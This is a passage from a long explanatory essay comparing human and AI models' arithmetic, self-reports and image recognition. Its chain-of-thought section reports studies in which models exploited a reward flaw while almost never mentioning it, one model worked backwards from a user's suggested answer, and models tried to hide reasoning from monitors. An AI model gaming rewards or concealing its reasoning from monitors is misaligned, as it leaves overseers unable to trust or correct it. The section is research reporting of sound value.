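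*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) argues that models use a rule of thumb that looks only one digit ahead. In this example the next column adds up to 9, so the rule doesn't show whether there will be a carry. Such problems are fairly rare when adding two numbers and more common when adding several.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of such errors. The researchers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, do 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers each. People carry whole numbers, but in the model the researchers found something more like a pressure to carry, which can take any value. It equals the total of the nearest column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the next column divided by 100, and so on. If those columns total 9 and 8, and there are no others, the pressure is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98. The true carry is the whole-number part, which is 0. But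 if noise in the network raises the model's estimate from 0.98 to 1.01, the model carries 1 and the digit comes out one too high.

As this predicts, mistakes clustered where the pressure was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues also used the model's internal signals to detect and correct many of its wrong digits. So the model often contained the information for the right digit when it wrote the wrong one.

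Larger models have made similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all since superseded), to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. In the other, it added the numbers as if one of them had been shifted a few places to the side.

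Pupils make both mistakes too, but the details of the models' mistakes are less human. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its software cuts long numbers into blocks of three digits, starting from the left, and other lengths leave one or two digits over. The carrying mistakes seemed independent of one another, so a model's chance of avoiding them shrinks with every borderline column, where the two digits add up to 9 or 10. A sum of two random hundred-digit numbers has about 19 such columns, so a model that fails on 1 per cent of them would make no carrying mistake in about 83 per cent of these sums.

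A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, usually by writing a short program. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result, as people also do when they use a calculator in a hurry.

Models can also write out column addition step by step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds that even then, neither the number of carries nor the length of the longest carry chain fully determines which sums are hard. The comparison with the 90 students is rough, since their experiment measured time and this one measured accuracy.

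### How alike are the two methods?

At Marr's middle level, the ways people and models add are more similar than one might expect. Adults remember most single-digit sums, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has the equivalent of a table of them. People can estimate the rough size of an answer separately from working it out exactly, and Haiku has a separate path for each. People notice when an answer is odd and should be even, and Llama-3.1-8B has neurons for odd and even sums. None of this looks much like column addition, so comparing models with that written procedure would have missed most of what they have in common with people.

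These similarities are quite general, however. Estimating the size of a sum and working out its last digit is a sensible way to add in a decimal system, and both people and models learned from numbers written in decimal. Memorising digit sums also saves work for anything that has to do many sums. The similarities support the argument that shared pressures produce shared methods, but only for the broad outline of those methods.

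People and language models differ most clearly in how they combine methods. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models diverge from people by running dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. Addition partly supports this. The children Siegler studied mostly chose one method for each sum, and someone who splits 36 + 59 into tens and ones gets 80 and 15 before combining them. Haiku runs its two paths at once and does not need either subtotal. The difference is probably one of degree, though, because people who quickly reject a wildly wrong answer may also be estimating while they calculate.

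It is harder to say whether people use anything like the dials. Their response times and reports don't suggest that they do, but neither would show how a brain stores the 6 in 6 + 9. Some of the apparent difference between people and language models may therefore just reflect the limits of what anyone can yet observe in people.

### How much the instruments can show

The accounts of the models have gaps as well. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does. The stand-in model doesn't reproduce the real one exactly, so each trace includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given where the model moves information between words, without explaining why. The interventions on the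 real model are therefore the most trustworthy evidence. They show, for example, that the 6-and-9 feature matters for the year 1995, but not that the trace includes everything else that matters.

Since then, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking a full understanding of models' mechanisms, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

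Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models, and that they could have studied the networks directly instead of building stand-ins. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lend this view some support, since Feucht and colleagues found them in the model itself. But those neurons are all in one layer of a fairly small model, and the researchers did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

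The strongest current models may add differently from those studied in detail, which are small or, in Haiku's case, two years old. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes could learn different algorithms. Lindsey reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People can learn less about a calculation from a model's written steps when the model does more of it internally.

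## How far people and models can report their own methods

The easiest way to find out how someone added 36 and 59 is to ask them. The children in Siegler's study could describe their methods fairly accurately, since their reports agreed with their response times. Claude 3.5 Haiku also described its method clearly, but the description was false. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how much people know about their own mental processes, and researchers can run some of the same experiments on models.

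### Stockings, strings and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made the classic case for doubting people's reports of their own methods. In its best-known experiment, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which pair was the best quality. All four pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

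The researchers found the position effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments. They suggest that shoppers may put off choosing the first things they see in case something better comes along. They also admit that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. But a reason such as the knit or the weave can't explain why anyone preferred one of four identical pairs.

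In 1931, Norman Maier studied how people solve problems by hanging two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory and asking people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension lead, and after each one Maier told them to do it a different way. Most couldn't find the fourth solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum.

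After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how the idea had come to them, they said things like "It just dawned on me". One, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

When questioned persistently, slightly under a third of people said that the moving cord had helped. Even these reports are doubtful, because Maier had also tried another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem. Everyone who saw this useless hint before the real one said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had played no part.

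Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments were mostly about everyday judgements. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Such a reason may have been right for about half of those who gave the expected answer, since 10 per cent would have given it without the word pairs, but the students' explanations sounded the same in either case.

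### Theories about oneself

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from such cases that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by remembering the mental process. They base these judgments on theories mostly picked up from their culture. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may simply be reporting why people in general enjoy parties, after a quick check that nobody they disliked was there.

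Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are sometimes right about the causes of their own behavior, as when a driver says she stopped because the light turned red. People should be right whenever the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. But in their view, even a correct report comes from a theory that happens to fit the case, not from observing the process.

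If people explain themselves with shared theories, an outsider with the same theories should explain them just as well. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long job application in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Since different readers saw different versions, the researchers could work out each fact's actual influence. Outsiders who never saw the application guessed how such facts would influence someone.

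The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the real influences | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, probably because everyone knows that grades are supposed to matter when judging intelligence. Their reports on the other three qualities were useless, but closely matched the outsiders' guesses. Accuracy can't explain this match, so both groups were very likely relying on the same theory of what influences such ratings.

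The figures are less reliable than they look because each correlation covers only five facts and compares group averages, which would hide a reader who knew exactly what had influenced her. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) argue that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, that people may have learned what answers to expect from cues in the experiments, and that the comparison with outsiders is confounded.

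*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) replies to the stocking study on philosophical grounds, without new data. It argues that sceptics are wrong to test whether people can identify the causes of a decision process, because introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself afterwards. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she felt each pair in turn and found the last one smoothest, and be wrong only about why it seemed smoothest.

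This is a fair defence of introspection, but it helps less in finding out her method. Whatever made the last of four identical pairs seem smoothest decided her choice, so an account without it misses the most important step.

### Thinking aloud

The other classic reply to Nisbett and Wilson is about when and how to ask. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) pointed out that psychologists had lumped together very different kinds of report. (Herbert Simon also had people think aloud over DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT and studied chess masters with Chase.) In their account, whatever a person is attending to sits briefly in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud just puts those contents into words as they arise. Someone who explains herself later has to search long-term memory, and if she finds nothing, she will probably work out an answer instead.

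Suppose someone adding 36 and 59 aloud says "eighty, fifteen, ninety-five". The first two numbers are intermediate results she needed to reach the third, and it would be odd for her to say them if she were counting on from 59. If an experimenter asks her at the end of the day how she generally adds, she may describe the method she learned at school.

Ericsson and Simon also predict what thinking aloud will leave out. People can't report how they recognise something, because only the result reaches short-term memory. They also report less of a skill as practice makes it automatic. The woman who says "fifteen" can't say how she got it from 6 and 9. Nisbett and Wilson borrow a similar example from the psychologist George Miller. When people are asked for their mother's maiden name, they answer at once, but if asked how they remembered it, they can only say that it just came to them.

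Reports made during a task agree well with what people do. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people sorted cards and stated their rule each time. They put a card somewhere other than where they had said in only 11 of 34,408 trials. In another experiment, people's reasons fitted their placements in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. These results don't quite prove that the stated rule produced the action. People might decide where to put a card in some other way and then state a rule that fits, though they would have to do this almost perfectly over thousands of trials.

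Ericsson and Simon objected that the questions in the experiments Nisbett and Wilson reviewed often came too late, and that people could answer many of them without remembering anything. Some questions were impossible to answer from memory. Someone who read the version of the job application with the spilled coffee can't remember how she would have rated the applicant without it, because that never happened. Shoppers couldn't remember a preference for the stockings on the right-hand side either, because each made only one choice and the preference only appears across the choices of many shoppers.

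The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accept that people often invent explanations afterwards. They still disagree mostly about whether people are ever aware of the process that leads from one intermediate result to the next. In mental arithmetic, both sides would probably trust a report of "eighty, fifteen, ninety-five" without expecting the person to explain how they got from one number to the next.

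### Choosing a home

Nisbett and Wilson mainly tested influences that they expected people to miss. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested considerations that people deliberately weigh. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, such as two homes to rent, that differed in nine features, including size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature and which of several methods they had used to decide. The methods included weighing all the features and taking shortcuts, such as looking only at the feature that mattered most.

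The researchers inferred the weights and the method that best explained each person's choices, and compared them with what the person had said. The average correlation between stated and inferred weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second, and 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

People were much less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent described it entirely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing, so they did know something about it.

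About half the people choosing homes used only one feature, and a rule such as always taking the cheaper home is easy to remember. This explains part of the success with weights, but when the researchers left these people out, the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Morris and colleagues also repeated the comparison with outside observers and gave them an advantage. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to infer the weights and method behind them. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not. Their correlations were still lower than the participants' own, at about 0.63 for homes (0.17 lower) and 0.32 for films (0.25 lower). They were also somewhat worse at identifying the method. The five studies had 1,144 participants, including 723 who made their own choices and 421 observers.

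This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that they couldn't get by watching themselves from outside or from general theories. It surprised the experts. Of 147 decision scientists who guessed the result for homes in advance, only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80, and the average guess was 0.44. (Their average guess about the method, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right.)

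The conditions favoured accurate reports, though. The experimenters had told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing, all nine features were in plain view, and each person had 100 choices to learn from. The people who judged stockings had none of these advantages. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who thought of themselves as insightful did no better than others, so a confident manner is little help in identifying whose reports are accurate.

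A weight measures how much a factor mattered over many choices, not the steps someone took to make them, so two people with the same weights could have reached their decisions quite differently. When Morris and colleagues did ask about steps, the reports were less accurate. People seem to know which factors they considered better than they know how they combined them.

### What surgeons leave out

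Practice makes it harder for experts to describe what they do. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", a line that Nisbett and Wilson quote before adding that we sometimes tell more than we can know. Polanyi meant that people can perform a skill, or tell very similar things apart, without being able to say how. This is now usually called tacit knowledge. One example is a chess master who sees a good move before being able to justify it.

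The steps of an operation can be listed, so researchers can count the ones that experts leave out when they explain it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) concerns cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens a blocked airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching it and compared what the experts said with a list of 46 steps. The researchers had compiled the list through cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that prompts people for the details they tend to skip.

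The experts left out 51 per cent of the actions, 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, only 13 per cent of the time.

These results resemble a figure that people who train teachers and instructors often quote: experts leave out about 70 per cent of what they know or decide. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, in which Yates, Feldon and Clark describe a training course, applies the figure to decisions in a complex task but does not specify the tasks or experts. The figure probably comes from studies of surgeons. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2007) investigated whether cognitive task analysis could capture steps and decision points in surgical teaching. Yates, Sullivan and someone named Clark also co-wrote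 *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), which states more cautiously that experts "often omit critical information" about their judgements and decisions. So the figure seems to come from a small group of researchers who also teach cognitive task analysis, the technique meant to recover what experts leave out.

The 2014 figures cover only one operation, and they don't support the 70 per cent estimate for every kind of step. The list contained five decisions, so with three experts the 73 per cent means 11 omissions out of a possible 15. Two more or two fewer would have given 87 or 60 per cent. Over all 46 steps, the experts left out about 60 per cent. It is reasonable to say that these surgeons left out more than half of what they knew, but there is no good reason to think that all experts leave out 70 per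 cent.

The same experts could describe many of the steps they had left out, but had not thought to mention them. When they described the operation in an interview, they mentioned 44 per cent of the steps unprompted and 66 per cent once the interviewer began to prompt them. But the list of steps itself came from interviews with surgeons, so it leaves out any step that no surgeon can describe. If such steps exist, the true share of missing steps is higher.

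Experts can also give an accurate account for the wrong reason. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers reported how heavily they relied on various indicators, and were at least partly right. They suggest that these people were remembering rules from their training and could have given the same answers before making any judgements. If so, their reports would be correct as long as they followed those rules, but a reader couldn't tell from the reports when they had stopped.

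### The textbook answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it seems to have described a method it had not used. It said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens to get 95. This correctly describes column addition, but the researchers' trace showed that the model had combined a rough estimate of the total with a memorised last digit.

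Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and it learned to add by whatever means produced correct answers. Nothing in training connected the two. A model that predicts human text well should say that it carried the 1, because a person is more likely to write that than to describe the model's two paths.

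The model's explanation is similar to that of the students who said that their mothers used Tide. Both explanations are plausible ones from the surrounding culture, and both would have sounded the same if they had been true. It would be a mistake to call the model's explanation a lie, since there is no evidence that the model had the true account and withheld it.

The model had one advantage over the students. When it wrote its explanation, it could still draw on the internal states that produced 95, because a language model can use the states it computed for earlier words as it writes each new one. A person's short-term memory of a sum fades in seconds. So there is no obvious technical reason why a model couldn't describe its own calculation more accurately than a person can, though its training would have to encourage this.

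### Training models to describe their choices

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) gave such a reason in *Self-Interpretability*. (Morris is the psychologist who ran the study of homes and films.) They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on choices between things like flats, loans and holidays. The choices followed weights that the researchers had picked at random, so a model might learn to give natural light in a flat a lot of weight and quiet very little. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

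The models could then report the weights they had learned with fair accuracy. They could not have inferred these from common beliefs about what people want from a flat, because the weights were random. After the researchers trained the models on examples of correct reports, their reports became more accurate, including for kinds of decision the examples had not covered.

This result is more encouraging than Haiku's description of carrying, but the two are compatible. Haiku had to describe steps, while these models had to describe how heavily they weighed various factors. People are also better at the second task. It also helped that the researchers knew the right answers and could train the models towards them. Doing the same for addition would require first tracing how the model adds, and by then its own account would be less useful.

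In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations. They trained a second model, the outsider, on many examples of the first one's actual behaviour so that it could make the same predictions. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. This worked on simple tasks, such as predicting a property of a short answer, but not on more complicated ones. So at least some models can do better than an outsider within a narrow range of tasks, unlike the readers of the job application.

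### Does a chain of thought show what drove the answer?

Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This looks much more like thinking aloud than like explaining oneself afterwards. It may even be better than thinking aloud, because the text also serves as working memory. When a model writes down an intermediate total, its later steps can read that total from the text, just as a pupil can when working on paper.

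But a model doesn't have to use what it writes, and it can use things it never writes down. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what really drove the answer. To measure this, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, essentially ran Maier's experiment on language models. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

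On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Slightly under a third of Maier's subjects reported his hint, but the similarity means little because they spoke afterwards and under questioning.

In a second test, the researchers trained models in settings with a flaw that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning in those five settings would have missed nearly all of the exploitation.

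Hints are an artificial way to mislead a model, and the problem seems to be smaller without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that systematically answers yes to both, and argues for each answer, can't be getting both from its stated reasons. They found this pattern in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually didn't mention hints, yet it almost never contradicted itself in this way. How faithful a model is found to be depends on what might be influencing it and whether the test can detect that influence.

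Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation behind one unfaithful chain of thought. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't easily calculate such a cosine. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4, but the trace showed that it had taken the suggested 4 and worked backwards to find a cosine that would lead to it. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. On an easier problem, with a square root that the model could calculate, its written steps matched its internal ones.

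The written steps in the two cases look equally good, but an observer might use the fact that a model needs to write out its steps only for some tasks. A model can act on a hint as simple as "the answer is 4" without writing anything, but it has to write out a long calculation that it can't do internally. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* and found that models had trouble hiding their reasoning on tasks that were too hard for them without it.

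This is close to Ericsson and Simon's account of people, whose subjects could report whatever had to pass through short-term memory. Similarly, a model's written steps are informative when the calculation has to pass through the text. In both cases, the unreported part is whatever the system can do in a single step. That part grows with practice in people, and it could grow in models as they become more capable. All the measurements above come from models of 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages are out of date, and chains of thought from stronger models may well leave out more.

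### What an explanation is worth

People's reports are most reliable when they describe something they were paying attention to and are given during the task or immediately afterwards. People can also say fairly well what mattered to them in a deliberate choice, especially if they knew somebody would ask. Their explanations of snap judgements, sudden ideas and well-practised skills are much less reliable, and failing to mention a step is not evidence that they skipped it.

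A model's written steps are most informative about its method on problems it can't solve without them. Researchers can check whether it depends on the steps by changing one and seeing whether the answer changes with it, or by making the model answer without any. A model's reports of what it takes into account can also be useful if someone has compared them with its choices on the same kind of decision. If a model does a calculation internally and explains it afterward, the explanation is weak evidence of how it did the calculation unless someone has checked it against the model's internal workings.

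A human-sounding explanation is weak evidence of a human method because we would expect a model to give one whatever method it used. Suppose a model that carries the 1 reports doing so 99 per cent of the time, and a model that adds in some other way gives the same report 95 per cent of the time because it was trained on the same textbooks. Someone who thought the two methods equally likely should raise their estimate that the model carried the 1 from 50 to 51 per cent after reading that report. The figures are invented, but Haiku's answer shows that the rate of such reports from models that add in other ways can't be very low.

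Self-reports are stronger evidence when they include unexpected details. Ericsson and Simon argue that someone merely agreeing that they used subgoals to solve a problem shows little, because anyone could say so. But if they immediately name particular subgoals that fit the rest of their behaviour, it is hard to see where the answer came from except memory. By this standard, Haiku would have given strong evidence of its method if it had said that it estimated a total near 92 and separately worked out that the answer ended in 5.

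The same words from a newer model would be weaker evidence that it can report its own method, because accounts of how Haiku adds have been public since 2025 and were probably in its training data.

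## Image recognition: matching answers, errors and brain activity

People can't reliably say how they recognise things. Someone who spots a dog in a blurry photograph may mention its ears, even if the ears played no part. Researchers therefore need other evidence to compare people with image networks. They can count how many pictures each gets right, check whether both get the same ones wrong, work out which cues each relies on, and compare activity in the network with activity in the brain.

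### How many pictures they get right

Until a few years ago, people recognised distorted pictures far better than networks did. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that the best networks have caught up. The researchers invented six distortions, because pictures from the web include blurred and grainy ones, and networks trained on them might do well on those distortions through practice alone. One distortion rebuilt the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another covered parts of it with stickers. Nineteen students looked at distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each and sorted them into 16 categories, such as dog, boat or chair. The best network roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and did far better on the other three.

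Some pictures are still much harder for models than for people. *GestaltBench* (2026) uses pictures whose subject can be seen only by joining up scattered cues. People recognised 67 per cent of the subjects in a set of 60 pictures, while none of the three vision-language models (which process both pictures and text) recognised more than 30 per cent in the same set. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a wider test that also includes text-only questions, models tended to do worst on the kinds of question that people found easiest (the correlation between their accuracies was −0.64). Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest kinds for people and the hardest for models.

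A gap as large as the one in *GestaltBench* shows that the models lack something people have, provided that the test was fair to both. The choice of pictures can make a test unfair. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a case in which networks seemed unlike people on cropped pictures chosen with human viewers, but the difference went the other way on crops chosen with a network. Equal accuracy shows much less than a large gap does, because two observers who each recognise 90 pictures out of 100 might miss the same ten or have no mistakes in common.

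### Which pictures they miss

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of shared mistakes called error consistency. Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. But accurate observers agree on most pictures anyway, simply because they are usually right. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on this share of the pictures:

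c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁p₂ is the chance that both are right, and the rest is the chance that both are wrong. If c_obs is the share on which they actually agree, error consistency, or κ (kappa), is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same pictures.

For two observers who are each 90 per cent correct, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each misses ten pictures out of 100. If five of those are the same, both are wrong on five pictures, only one is wrong on ten, and both are right on 85. They agree on 90, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. Other amounts of overlap give these results:

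| Pictures that both miss | Pictures on which they agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain κ more intuitively in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. For two equally accurate observers, we would expect a κ of 0.44 if one copied 44 per cent of the other's results and did the rest independently.

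Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored only 0.07 with people. CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, also scored 0.07 with people. It scored 0.71 with ResNet-50, so its brain-like design had hardly changed which pictures it missed.

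Young children resemble adults more than networks do. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), people from different age groups, the youngest aged four to six, had an average κ of 0.36 with one another on distorted pictures, while networks averaged 0.13 with people. Since a six-year-old has had far less experience than an adult, differences in experience probably don't fully explain the gap between people and networks.

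According to Geirhos and colleagues, two systems that share a method must make similar mistakes, but similar mistakes don't prove that they share one. Similar mistakes clearly aren't proof, since two quite different ways of recognising a dog may both fail when the photograph is too dark. But some mistakes are random, so systems that share a method can also make different ones. Two copies of one program running on faulty hardware, for example, would fail on different inputs. People make random mistakes too, so the right benchmark for a network's agreement with people is how much people agree with each other, not a perfect score of 1.

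### How close current models come

Whether models agree with people as closely as people agree with one another now depends on the task. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared 20 models with people who answered questions about pictures. When people could take their time, each person's agreement with the others was 0.51 or 0.63, depending on the procedure, while the best model scored about 0.4. When people had only a brief look, their agreement fell to 0.37 or 0.39, so a model that scored 0.4 in that condition would agree with people about as closely as they agree with one another.

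*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as belonging together. The strongest models had a κ of 0.54 to 0.59 with people, above the average of 0.49 for pairs of people. Individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, and there were only ten people, so the difference doesn't show that the models match people better than people match each other. But on this task, the best models' mistakes predicted a person's mistakes about as well as another person's did.

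Older models do worse on distorted photographs. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, so that different types, such as blur and noise, could be compared fairly. None of the models they tested, which were several years old, agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers (a newer design) did when the distortion was mild, but less when it was severe.

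They also checked whether two observers who miss the same picture give the same wrong answer, which κ does not measure. If one calls a dog a cat and the other calls it a boat, κ still counts that as agreement. With mild distortions, people and models gave the same wrong answer moderately often, so some pictures seem to mislead both in the same way.

A serious problem with κ is that a model's score can fall as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose people recognise 75 pictures out of 100 and a network recognises 95. Even if people miss all five of the pictures that the network misses, people and network agree on only 80, where chance would give 72.5, so κ can't be higher than 0.27. As *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out, κ necessarily approaches 0 as the model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent. A low score for a nearly perfect model is therefore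 almost no evidence about its method.

This weakens one of the conclusions in *LAION-C*. Li and colleagues found κ values between 0 and 0.4, and concluded that the best models do better than people because they use different strategies. On the three distortions where models were far more accurate than people, κ could not have been high whatever strategies the models used. The argument is stronger for the three distortions where people and models did about equally well.

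Earlier studies also rarely gave margins of error. Klein and colleagues calculated them for a well-known comparison of people with 52 networks. They confirmed the main finding, that people agreed with one another more than with any network, but the margins overlapped for most of the differences between networks. Even with 400 pictures, the margin for a single κ spans about 0.2, roughly as much as the gap between people and networks in that comparison. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures and an accuracy of around 75 per cent. If a network still scores well below the agreement between people under those conditions, it is probably not recognising the pictures the way people do.

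### Shape against texture

Error consistency can show that people and networks differ, but not how. One early explanation was that they rely on different cues. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a dog whose surface looks like clocks. They measured shape bias, which is the share of shape answers ("dog") among all answers that match either the shape or the texture ("clock"). It averaged 96 per cent for people and was 21 per cent for a standard ResNet-50.

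The difference largely disappeared within a few years. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested programs that normally generate pictures from text. One of them, Imagen, produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To make it classify a picture, the researchers added noise to the picture and had Imagen remove it once for each category, guided by a description such as "a bad photo of a dog". Imagen's answer was the category whose reconstruction came closest to the original. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it gave Imagen a shape bias of 99 per cent.

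Some of their results appear below. The accuracy and κ figures are averages over 17 sets of altered pictures, so ResNet-50 scores higher here than it did on conflicting cues alone.

| System | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, with noise added in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, with noise added in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |
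| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

Noise probably increases shape bias because it hides fine detail such as fur before it hides an outline. The tested systems that did well on blurred pictures also tended to have a strong shape bias. The researchers shrank Imagen's pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, which also removed texture detail. Small pictures can't fully explain the shape bias, though, since another generator, Stable Diffusion, worked with much larger ones and still had a shape bias of 93 per cent.

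The claim that people rely on shape and networks on texture is therefore out of date, although it was fair for the networks of 2019. But relying on shape, as people do, did not make networks fail on the same pictures as people. Adding noise in both training and testing raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21 to 78 per cent, while its agreement with people fell slightly. Imagen made the most human-like mistakes of any system in the study, but it still agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other, and it was much worse than they were at recognising rotated pictures.

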